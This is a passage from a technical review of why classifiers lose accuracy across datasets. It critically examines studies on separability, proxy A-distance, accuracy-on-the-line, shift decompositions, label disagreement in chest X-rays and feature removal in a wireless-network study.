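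The usual remedy is to rescale each dataset before training or testing. Yasrebi and colleagues compared two rescaling methods, simple standardisation and the more elaborate ComBat, on eight breast cancer datasets. Patients still clustered by dataset after standardisation, while ComBat mixed them much better. Yet predictors built from the merged data did about equally well with either method, so a visible difference between datasets need not affect prediction.

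Rescaling can also introduce errors when class proportions differ between the two datasets. Suppose half the patients in A are positive but only 10% in B, and a single gene has the distribution just described in both. Its average is 0 in A and −0.8 in B. Centring B on its own average moves the effective cut-off from 0 to −0.8, so the classifier wrongly flags 42% of healthy patients instead of 16%.

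## Can the drop be predicted before testing?

Measuring the drop requires labelled examples from the target dataset, which may be expensive or may not exist yet. Researchers have therefore tried to predict transfer from earlier measurements, such as how well a dataset's classes separate or how closely its inputs resemble those of another dataset.

### Class separability

Hossain and colleagues asked whether one number per dataset could forecast transfer among five collections of chest X-rays, all with the labels "normal" and "pneumonia". They passed the images through a network with fixed weights, which had learned from NIH X-rays, and recorded the 1,024 activations of its next-to-last layer. For each image i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other images of its own class, and b(i) its average distance to the images of the other class. Then

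s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the dataset's Silhouette Score is the average of s(i). It is close to 1 when the classes form tight clusters far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Dataset | Patients | Silhouette Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kermany | Children, one medical centre | 0.154 |
| NIH-RSNA | Adults, United States | 0.127 |
| PadChest | Adults, Spain | 0.067 |
| CheXpert | Adults, Stanford | 0.033 |
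| PRF | Children, rural Bangladesh | 0.009 |

Hossain and colleagues then trained a classifier for each of the 20 source-target pairs in two ways. In direct transfer, the classifier learned from the source alone. In adaptation, it also received unlabelled target images, and training encouraged it to use features that a second network could not use to tell the two datasets apart. The mean AUROC was 0.830 for direct transfer and 0.866 with adaptation.

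| Result | With adaptation | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a dataset's separability and the average AUROC on it as a target | 0.934 | 0.850 |
| Correlation between a dataset's separability and the average AUROC of classifiers trained on it | −0.922 | −0.706 |
| Pairs in which AUROC was higher towards the more separable dataset | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correlation between the size of the difference in separability and the pair's average AUROC | −0.30 | −0.32 |

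Classifiers scored higher when the dataset they were tested on was more separable, and lower when the dataset they were trained on was. The sign of the difference in separability between two datasets predicted which direction of transfer would score higher, but neither correlation with the size of the difference was statistically significant (last row).

Five datasets is a very small sample. Hossain and colleagues give a p-value of 0.001 for getting all ten pairs right with adaptation, which treats the pairs as ten independent coin tosses. But the predictions all come from a single ranking of the five datasets, and only 120 rankings are possible. One of them would get all ten pairs right with adaptation, a probability of 0.008, and 12 would get at least eight right in direct transfer. The researchers did not correct for testing several relationships, and they describe the findings as exploratory.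 When they repeated the analysis with a network trained on CheXpert images, every correlation kept its sign, though the one for sources with adaptation weakened from −0.922 to −0.761.

The adapted scores are also higher than a hospital could expect. For each pair, Hossain and colleagues reported the classifier's highest AUROC on the target's test images at any point in training. Finding that point requires the target's labels, so reporting the highest score may account for some of the apparent benefit of adaptation.

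A more serious problem is that an easy target raises the score of any classifier, wherever it was trained. Suppose the source made no difference at all, and every classifier tested on dataset T scored t_T. A classifier trained on S would then average

(Σt − t_S) / 4

over the other four datasets, where Σt is the sum over all five. This average is lower when S is an easy dataset, simply because the test omits S itself. The correlation between separability and performance as a source would be exactly −0.934, the mirror image of the correlation for targets. The observed value is −0.922. In direct transfer the mirror image would be −0.850, and the observed correlation is weaker than that. The directions fit too, since the average scores on each target alone would give the same prediction as separability in nine of the ten pairs.

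Swapping source and target also swaps an easy test for a hard one, so a predictable asymmetry is not direct evidence that the source's class structure matters, contrary to what Hossain and colleagues argue. The source may still have some effect, because classifiers trained on Kermany averaged 0.816 with adaptation and should have averaged at least 0.84 if the source made no difference. Target-referenced drops would better separate the source's effect from the test's difficulty. The researchers measured the home scores needed to compute these drops for direct transfer, but analysed only the raw cross-dataset scores.

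Their explanation for the poor sources resembles masking in the colour and shape example. Networks trained on the two most separable datasets had 90% to 95% training accuracy almost from the start and stopped improving within a few epochs (passes through the data). A few strong features specific to the dataset may have been enough to reach this accuracy, leaving little error from which the networks could learn others. But the researchers point out that the speed of training also depends on a dataset's size and class balance, and they did not examine which features the networks used.

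### Distance between inputs

Separability requires labels, so anyone who can compute it for the target could also test a classifier there. Without target labels, researchers can still compare the inputs. A common method is to train a domain classifier, which predicts which of the two datasets an input came from. If its error rate is e, the proxy A-distance is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

This distance is 0 when the domain classifier can only guess and 2 when it never makes a mistake. Schat, Kouw and colleagues tried it on simulated brain scans in *The Data Representativeness Criterion* (2020). They trained networks to label small patches of a scan as grey matter, white matter or fluid, using 105,000 patches from one simulated scanner and 500 from one of six others, then tested the networks on that other scanner. For the four most similar scanners, the error rate rose from 6% to 30% as the distance grew.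 The other two scanners both had distances close to 2, but error rates of 84% and 46%.

Guessing at random among three tissues would be wrong 67% of the time. An error rate of 84% therefore suggests that the relationship between a patch's appearance and its tissue type had changed, which a distance computed without labels cannot show. Schat and colleagues also proposed a cut-off criterion that compares the domain classifier's output with reference distributions for similar and dissimilar datasets. They could not compute it for the two most distant scanners, and for two of the other four, the result depended on which reference distribution they used. They suggest choosing the distribution based on how much performance loss is acceptable, but finding out how much loss each distribution corresponds to would require the kind of performance test that the criterion is meant to replace.

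The colour and shape example shows that accuracy can drop even when the distance between two datasets' inputs is 0. In dataset A, as before, colour matches the label 95% of the time and shape 80%. In dataset B, these two figures are swapped. Red, blue, round and square objects then occur in the same combinations and proportions in both datasets, so the distance is 0. A classifier trained on A follows colour, so its accuracy falls from 95% on A to 80% on B, where following shape would give 95%.

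Distances for individual features might at least reveal what has changed. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, studied photographs from an underwater camera in a Swiss lake. One of their networks was 92% accurate on held-out images from its own dataset but 77% accurate on images from ten other days. They described each image by 67 features of colour, shape, size and texture, and compared each feature's distribution in the training images with its distribution on each of the ten days. Their measure was the Hellinger distance,

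H = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

where p_i and q_i are the shares of images in the two sets whose feature value falls in bin i. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

When they computed the distances separately for each species or other class, larger distances went with larger losses. No single feature stood out, and those most closely tied to the losses included measures of colour, shape, size and orientation. But computing distances by class requires labels. They say in the main text that, without labels, the distance gives a reasonable rough estimate of the fall in F1, though not in accuracy. In the appendix, however, they conclude that neither fall correlates well with the distance.

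### Bounds that allow for overlap

A distance between datasets gives the same warning about every classifier. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, instead estimate the worst error that one particular classifier is likely to make. They build on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first as often as possible on the source and disagree as often as possible on the target. Apart from an allowance for sample size, the predicted limit on the target error is

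source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source)

If some target inputs look just like source inputs, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree on the same kind of input, which makes its training unstable. Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier to find these inputs and reduce the critic's reward for disagreeing on them. On several real datasets, this gave tighter limits that remained reliable.

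The method assumes that one labelling rule holds in both datasets, and that where the inputs overlap, the classifier is no less accurate on the target than on the source. The swapped colour and shape example breaks these assumptions. The inputs have the same distribution in both datasets, so any critic disagrees with the classifier equally often on each, and the predicted limit on target error is the source error of 5%, but the actual target error is 20%. The full bound includes λ, the combined error of the best single rule for both datasets, which would cover the difference, but we can't calculate it without target labels.

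Tests on many datasets also suggest caution about predicting the drop without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. Some methods use distances, and others use a model's confidence or the agreement between models. Most did well when the target was a copy of the source with artificial corruption such as fog or blur, but they generally failed on natural differences between datasets. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) trained 50 networks on radar images and measured the share of test data that each network represented as similar to its training data. This share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the datasets.

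### Similar vocabulary

With text, researchers can compare the words. Larochelle and Khoury (2020), in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection*, took eight collections of online messages and split each into abusive and ordinary messages, which gave 16 portions. They represented each portion by a list of word weights,

(1 + log n) · log(16 / D)

where n is the number of times the word occurs in that portion and D is the number of portions that contain it. They then computed the cosine similarity between portions, trained the same kind of network on each collection, and tested every network on all eight.

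Of the 64 tests, 8 evaluated a network on the collection it was trained on. Another 6 were between the three collections with the most similar vocabularies, two from Wikipedia discussions and one from comments on news sites, and the networks did about as well on these as on their own collections. In the remaining 50, the similarity was below 0.1 and the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Larochelle and Khoury conclude that performance is unpredictable when similarity is low, which it usually is.

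Something other than high similarity may explain the six good results. The three collections are also the largest, and some of the training messages in one Wikipedia collection appear in the test set of the other. The low similarities are partly a product of the formula, which gives a word that occurs in all 16 portions a weight of log(16/16), or 0. An insult that appears hundreds of times in the abusive messages of every collection, and just once in the ordinary messages of each, would therefore add nothing to the similarity, although it would be an excellent shared feature. This could explain how a network scored 0.95 on a collection that seemed to share almost no vocabulary with the one it was trained on. A fairer test would list the words that predict abuse in each collection and compare the lists using one of the overlap measures described earlier.

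### Accuracy on the line

Source accuracy is available for any classifier, and it often predicts which of several classifiers will do best on a given target. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on the target. They first transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then fell close to a straight line:

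Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ m · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + c

The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a later re-creation of that dataset, and for 98.4% among models tested on satellite images from later years. Training for longer, adding source data or changing settings usually moved a model along the line rather than off it.

Accuracy can still drop when models fall on the line. If m is 1 and c is −0.5, for instance, a model with 95% source accuracy has about 87% on the target, and one with 80% has about 63%. Drawing the line also requires testing some models on labelled target data. The line compares different models on one pair of datasets, so it is consistent with the idea that an easy dataset can be a poor source. The pattern is common enough in language models that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) statistically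 removes the effect of source performance before testing whether models that do well on one new dataset also do well on another.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals for detecting breast cancer. Among models with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

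In principle, the line could even slope downwards. In the colour and shape example with colour reversed in B, following colour instead of shape raises accuracy on A but lowers it on B. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such cases in real data. They retrained the final layer of ten networks already trained on Camelyon17, many times each, for one to ten epochs. In nearly all ten, longer training raised accuracy slightly at the source hospitals but lowered it at the new one.

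The range of source accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers varied much more. Target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point, then fell. They found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five further datasets without using the penalty.

They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models those studies chose. When they plotted only the Camelyon17 classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. Where the slopes are downward, the common practice of choosing a model by its source accuracy would discard the best models for the target.

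A positive correlation between source and target accuracy can also hide a negative one within a large part of the test data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 test images, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for a subset of the images with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60, so the positive correlation on the full set depended on the other 23%.

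A search like this is bound to find some pattern in the models it uses, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. Labelling errors could produce a small subset with a negative correlation, because better models would disagree with the wrong labels more often, but they are unlikely to explain one that covers most of the images. These subsets varied widely in size, however. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the test images.

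Salaudeen and colleagues also looked for such subsets by picking the target images farthest from the source images in CLIP's representation. The correlation on those images was often still positive, and sometimes more strongly positive than on randomly picked images.

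## Was the cause absent features, changed relations or different labels?

Researchers can measure a drop in accuracy using labelled examples from the target dataset, but the size of the drop doesn't show its cause. Accuracy can fall because the target contains feature values that the source lacked, because a shared feature relates differently to the label, or because the people who labelled the two datasets followed different rules.

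### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, divide distribution shift into two parts. They assume that some features determine the label in the same way in both datasets, and they measure the shift in all the others. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one dataset, such as pencil strokes when the source contains only photographs. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both datasets but go with different labels. Let p(z) and q(z) be the probability of a feature value z in the source and the target, S the set of values found in only one dataset, and T the set found in both. Then

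diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset.

In the colour and shape example, colour agrees with the label 95% of the time in A and 50% in B, and half the objects in each dataset are red. Colour then has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.45. If every object in B were red, blue would occur only in A, so the diversity shift would be 0.25 and the correlation shift would be 0.32.

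Both measures stay the same when p and q are swapped. The correlation shift is therefore 0.45 in both directions, even though the classifier trained on A loses 45 points on B and the one trained on B loses nothing on A.

Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts without a list of features. They train a network to tell which dataset an example comes from, given its image and its label, after balancing the classes so that prevalence gives no clue. The network reduces each image to eight numbers, which serve as z. They then estimate how densely each dataset fills this eight-dimensional space and sample 10,000 points from it. A point counts towards diversity shift if either density is practically zero (below 10⁻¹²), and towards correlation shift if both exceed 0.0005. For the second group, they derive p(y | z) and q(y | z) from separate density estimates for each class. Two samples of the same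 data scored 0.00 on both measures. Some of the other results were:

| Dataset | Difference between training and test images | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons or sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between a digit's colour and its class | 0.00 | 0.55 |
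| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 | None that people can easily see | 0.01 | 0.49 |

ImageNet-V2 is a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. Classifiers do worse on it, for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. Its estimated correlation shift of 0.49 suggests that the relation between some inconspicuous features and the labels has changed. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a density in eight dimensions. The Camelyon17 estimate is even less certain, since it exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80.

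The zeros in the last column also need careful interpretation. The network is trained to distinguish the datasets, and if it does so almost perfectly, the two densities barely overlap, leaving nothing from which to measure correlation shift. Ye and colleagues saw this trade-off when they added different amounts of blue to the coloured digits in training and test, which changed the estimated correlation shift even though the link between the original colours and the digits stayed the same. A correlation shift of 0.00 for PACS is therefore weak evidence that the features its images share have kept their relation to the labels.

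Ye and colleagues also compared 15 training methods designed for distribution shift with ordinary training. A method gained a point for each dataset on which its accuracy beat that of ordinary training by more than the standard error of ordinary training, and lost a point for each on which it fell short by more than that. On four datasets with mostly diversity shift, three methods had positive total scores and ten had negative ones. On three datasets with mostly correlation shift, two had positive totals and nine had negative ones. No method had a positive total on both groups.

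Even these few successes are modest. On PACS, the standard error for ordinary training rounds to zero, so a lead of 0.1 percentage points was enough to score a point. Both methods that finished ahead on correlation shift did so only because of Colored MNIST. Ordinary training was right 29.9% of the time on that dataset, while the best method, invariant risk minimisation, reached 60.2%. But invariant risk minimisation did worse than ordinary training on CelebA and about the same on NICO. When the researchers trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, ordinary training beat all three special methods they tried.

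### Dividing the drop

Diversity and correlation shift describe a pair of datasets, and Ye and colleagues warn that their size does not indicate how hard transfer will be. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, instead divide up the loss of a particular classifier. Let R_P(x) be its average loss on source examples with input x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on target examples with the same input. Comparing the two makes sense only at inputs that both datasets contain, so the researchers define a shared distribution s(x), proportional to

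p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is large only where both datasets have many examples. The increase in loss from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_s[R_P] − E_p[R_P], the effect of moving from the source's inputs to the shared ones. It is large if the target has more of the inputs that were already hard in the source.
2. E_s[R_Q − R_P], the effect of changing the relation between input and label while the inputs stay the same.
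3. E_q[R_Q] − E_s[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the target's. It is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

To estimate the terms, they train a domain classifier and use it to reweight the source and target examples. If the datasets are the same size, each example's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the other dataset.

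For the A-trained classifier in the colour and shape example, the 45-point drop divides into terms of 1.8, 33.7 and 9.5 points. The first and third terms, a quarter of the drop, count as a change in the inputs. Only how often colour matches the label changed between A and B, but this makes colour and shape conflict more often in B, which changes the mix of inputs. The division also depends on which features the researcher includes. Cai and colleagues allow any feature to replace the full input, and if colour alone replaces it, all 45 points fall under the second term.

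They tested the method on census data by creating shifts with known causes. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without education as a feature, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on all ages, and the third term was 17.2 points while the other two were close to zero.

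Cai and colleagues also examined a method that trains a network to use features with similar distributions in both datasets. On satellite images, performance dropped by 7.0 points with this method and 7.4 with ordinary training. Nearly all of the drop with ordinary training came from a change in the distribution of the network's features. With the other method, 5.3 points came from a change in the features' relation to the label, so making the distributions similar had not made the features equally predictive in both datasets.

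The method needs some overlap between the two sets of inputs, and it works only for losses that are averages over individual examples, which excludes F1 and AUROC.

### Tabular data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied this decomposition to census, taxi and traffic accident data from different places and years. In 87% of the dataset pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, they attributed over half of the drop to a changed relation between input and label, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. They examined seven pairs in detail. The last column below gives the share of the variation in target accuracy across thousands of models that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

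| Data | Source → target | Drop in points | Share from changed relation | Fit of line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
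| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The line fits best in the two cases where the inputs account for most of the drop. Liu and colleagues created the last case artificially by sampling different proportions of each age group within California. "Accuracy on the line", which Miller and colleagues found mainly in images, may therefore be a poor guide when the relation between features and labels changes. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the study with eight datasets, again found that changed relations were the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

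Liu and colleagues suspect that the cause is missing columns, such as education in the employment example. A table may omit the local economy or people's habits, and when these differ between two places, the same recorded values predict different labels. They expect missing information to matter less for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to choose the label.

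### Naming the features responsible

A large second term does not reveal which feature changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method for finding it, called SGShift. They keep the source-trained model as it is and learn a correction from labelled target examples. If h(x) is the model's score for an input, the corrected score is

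h(x) + Σ δ_j · x_j

where x_j is the value of feature j. Training chooses the weights δ_j to minimise the loss on the target plus a penalty, λ Σ |δ_j|, which keeps most of the weights at exactly zero. The features with non-zero weights are those whose relation to the label appears to have changed.

In the colour and shape example, the best weight for colour falls from 2.94 in A to 0 in B, while the best weight for shape stays the same. The ideal correction is therefore −2.94 for colour and 0 for shape, so SGShift would flag only colour.

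When features are correlated, the method can select the wrong ones. One version therefore adds a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial column that is correlated with the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to the label. A real feature counts as changed only if it is more useful to the correction than its knockoff. Lyu and colleagues tested this version on three medical datasets in which they had altered how the labels depended on randomly chosen features. When they altered only a few features, it ranked altered features above unaltered ones with an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99, while the best competing method scored 0.76 to 0.83. It still scored 0.82 to 0.95 when they altered more than 60% of the features.

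On the original medical data, corrections that used fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting the data to allow for different inputs recovered at most 15%, and reweighting for different class proportions less than 25% on average. In 87 cases, an income model trained in one American state did worse in another. A correction to fewer than half of the features was enough in every case, and many cases needed fewer than 5% of the features.

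Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a correction that adjusts only a few features doesn't prove that only a few features caused the failure. If ten correlated features all changed a little, adjusting one of them might correct most of the resulting error. SGShift also learns from the target dataset's labels, so it cannot show whether a feature has lost its meaning or people have changed how they assign labels.

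Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, trained a network to find the columns whose distribution differs between two datasets, such as readings from a faulty sensor. Unless the label is one of the columns, this kind of search can completely miss a change in how features relate to the label. For example, it would miss the change if colour and shape swapped how reliably they predict the label.

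### Different labels

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that chest X-ray classifiers fail on other datasets mainly because the labels differ, rather than the images. If two hospitals mean different things by "infiltration", a classifier that has learned one hospital's meaning perfectly will still score badly at the other.

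Their most direct evidence comes from NIH X-rays that other groups had relabelled, often disagreeing with the original labels. For pneumonia, the F1 score between old and new labels was only 10%, partly because the relabelled set treats any lung opacity as pneumonia. Two independent relabellings for opacity agreed better, with an F1 of 73%. Even within one project, three readers did not reach a unanimous decision about opacity in 10% of images.

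Performance also varied by diagnosis. In a talk on the study, Cohen and colleagues gave these AUROCs for a model trained on NIH data:

| Diagnosis | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |

All five diagnoses use the same images, so the researchers doubt that a difference in the images could explain why some transfer well and others badly. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a difference in the images can affect some diagnoses more than others. A different scanner might blur small nodules but leave large areas of consolidation visible. A shortcut can also be specific to one diagnosis, as when patients with one disease are more likely to have their X-ray taken on a particular machine.

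The researchers then compared the models with one another. They applied networks trained on different collections to the same test images, choosing the best cut-off for each network on each test set so that a misplaced cut-off could not cause disagreement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen),

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. Networks trained on the same collection from different random starts had a kappa of 0.75 to 0.86, which is roughly the highest agreement to expect. Some networks trained on different collections agreed closely with each other yet both had a low AUROC. That pattern would arise if the two had learned the same concept and the test labels followed another, although it would also arise if they shared a misleading feature. Other pairs both had a high AUROC but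 agreed poorly.

In a final experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained one network with a separate output for every combination of collection and diagnosis. Each output had its own weights on the network's 1,024 features, and a penalty pushed the weights for the same diagnosis towards each other. The weights for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between collections, so the same features led to different predictions in different collections. Either different labels or changed relations would produce this result. For example, a hospital might label fibrosis differently, or a marker on its images might happen to coincide with fibrosis.

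Relabelling can separate the effects of different labels from those of changed relations. If one panel of doctors labels X-rays from both hospitals by one rule, and the source-trained classifier does much better on the target's new labels than on its old ones, the old labels were part of the problem. Any remaining drop needs another explanation. In the hospital pneumonia experiments of Zech and colleagues, different labelling cannot explain why the networks relied increasingly on the hospital, because the experiments changed only the link between hospital and disease. Both causes can be present in the same collections.

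The decompositions described above do not separate changed relations from different labels. Ye and colleagues assume that both datasets follow the same labelling rule, so their method would count a difference in labelling as correlation shift. The method of Cai and colleagues would count it in the second term. Some of the large share attributed to changed relations in tabular data may therefore come from changes in what the labels mean.

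### Prevalence and random label errors

A change in prevalence can lower some scores even when every feature works as well as before. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of positive cases and correctly clears 90% of negative ones. If half the examples are positive, 89% of those it flags are positive. If only 10% are positive, the figure falls to 47%, and F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.59. Researchers can check for this effect by comparing the two error rates separately, or the AUROC, because none of these depends on prevalence. For other scores, they can resample the target to match the source's class proportions. If the drop persists, prevalence is not the whole cause.

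Random errors in the target's labels lower the AUROC as well. With equal classes and a share e of labels flipped at random, a true AUROC of a becomes

a(1 − 2e) + e

so 10% of wrong labels turn 0.95 into 0.86. The target-referenced drop helps here, because the same errors lower the score of a target-trained classifier. If that classifier and the source-trained one have true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.75, a difference of 0.20, the errors reduce their scores to 0.86 and 0.70, a difference of 0.16. Random errors in the test labels can therefore shrink a target-referenced drop but cannot create one.

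Systematic differences in labelling can make a classifier perform worse on the target dataset than one trained there, because the target-trained classifier learns the local labelling rule. Cohen and colleagues found that training on local data worked better than training on larger outside collections, and they suggest that the models were adapting to local labelling habits. Random labelling error alone can't explain such a gap, but ruling out a different labelling rule requires new labels.

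### Overfitting and the amount of source data

A classifier that has memorised its training examples will do worse on any new data, including new data from the source. The drop from training examples to held-out source examples measures this overfitting, and the further drop to the target measures the effect of changing datasets. Cai and colleagues calculated the second drop. Lyu and colleagues, for example, report that a model for detecting lupus from gene activity had an AUROC of 1.0 on Europeans and 0.84 on Asians. The data covered 1,000 genes but only 149 Europeans. If the perfect score came from patients in the training set, some of the difference could be due to overfitting.

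Enlarging the source dataset provides a second check, because a drop caused by overfitting should shrink, like one caused by sparse data near the boundary. When relations have changed, the target error may not merely level off but grow. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, prove this for ridge regression, a form of linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let **β** be the true weights of the features in the source and **β̃** those in the target. When the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the target error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

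|**β̃**|² with no training data, and |**β** − **β̃**|² with unlimited source data

With no source data, the model predicts zero for everything, and with unlimited source data it learns the source's weights **β** exactly. Suppose some features keep their weights in the target and the rest become useless, and let r be the share of |**β**|² from the features that keep their weights. The target error is then r|**β**|² with no data and (1 − r)|**β**|² with unlimited data. If r is 0.3, the error is higher with unlimited data (0.7|**β**|²) than with none (0.3|**β**|²).

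More source data can first reduce the target error and then increase it. This happens when the features that changed are ones that vary little, because a model needs more examples to learn those than to learn features that vary a lot. The researchers set the regularisation penalty to the best value for the source at every sample size, which rules out double descent as the explanation. In double descent, poorly regularised models temporarily get worse as their training data grows.

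Classifiers for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing showed a similar pattern. The researchers broke the test images into components and shuffled the low-variance ones between images, so that those components no longer carried information about the label. Classifiers trained on more images did worse when few components remained intact, but better when most did. An improvement with more data therefore does not prove that every component kept the same relation to the label.

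## Does removing the unshared features close the gap?

If accuracy drops because some features predict the label in only one of two datasets, a classifier trained without those features should do better on the other dataset. Accuracy should also depend less on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Removing the features therefore tests the explanation directly, as long as removing other features does not help just as much.

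### A wireless network with moving devices

The clearest positive result comes from computer networking. Schweitzer, Danilchenko and Stulman (2026), in *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML*, trained classifiers to tell from the traffic of a simulated wireless network whether its devices were running a certain defence against attack. In one dataset the devices stood still, and in the other they moved at a brisk walking pace. Each dataset had 40,000 examples, half of them with the defence running, and 33 features. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on feature sets of different sizes:

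| Number of features | Accuracy, static → moving | Accuracy, moving → static | AUROC, static → moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.746 | 0.868 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.890 |
| 4 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.897 |
| 9 | 0.709 | 0.853 | 0.856 |
| 13 | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.847 |
| 33 | 0.672 | 0.843 | 0.835 |

With four features, accuracy was 86.4% in one direction and 85.9% in the other. Adding more features made little difference from moving to static, but from static to moving, accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points between five and nine features. With 13 or more features, the two directions differed by about 17 percentage points.

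Six of the 33 features measured timing, such as the average delay of a packet and how much that delay varied. Based on the class separations that Schweitzer and colleagues report, average delay had a usefulness of about 0.48 in the static data but only 0.10 in the moving data. When they removed all six timing features, the accuracy of the classifier trained on static data and tested on moving data rose from 66.4% to 79.5%, while accuracy in the other direction did not change. As with colour in the colour and shape example, only the classifier trained where the timing features were useful had learned to rely on them.

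Two control experiments support this reading. Removing six other features at random had no effect. Neither did removing the six features whose class separation changed most between the datasets, excluding the timing features and the chosen four. A large change in class separation was therefore not enough to make a feature harmful, perhaps because the classifier hardly relied on those six. Removing any single timing feature raised accuracy by at most about two points, as expected if the other timing features carried much the same information.

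The researchers used target labels to choose the four features. They ranked the features by importance in each dataset, kept those near the top of both rankings, and chose the cutoff that gave the highest average accuracy across datasets. The 86% is therefore a best case. A developer without target labels could not repeat the search, and a developer with enough labels could train on the target directly, which gave 88.0% on the static data and 90.1% on the moving data with the same four features. The result does not depend on this particular set of features, though. The researchers ranked importance in six ways, and every resulting set brought the two directions within 0.03 of each other.

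One of the four features, how much throughput varies between data streams, is not shared by the usual measure, because its usefulness was about 0.55 in the static data and 0.02 in the moving data. Yet removing it lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on moving data by 0.9 points, so it helps in combination with the others. Selecting features by their individual usefulness in both datasets would have excluded it.

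Part of the improvement also came from the cut-off. Choosing the cut-off on labelled target data raised the accuracy of the static-trained classifier with all 33 features from 67.2% to 75.9% on moving data. The four features beat the full set by 19.2 points, of which 8.6 came from a better-placed cut-off and 10.6 from better ranking.

### The price of removal

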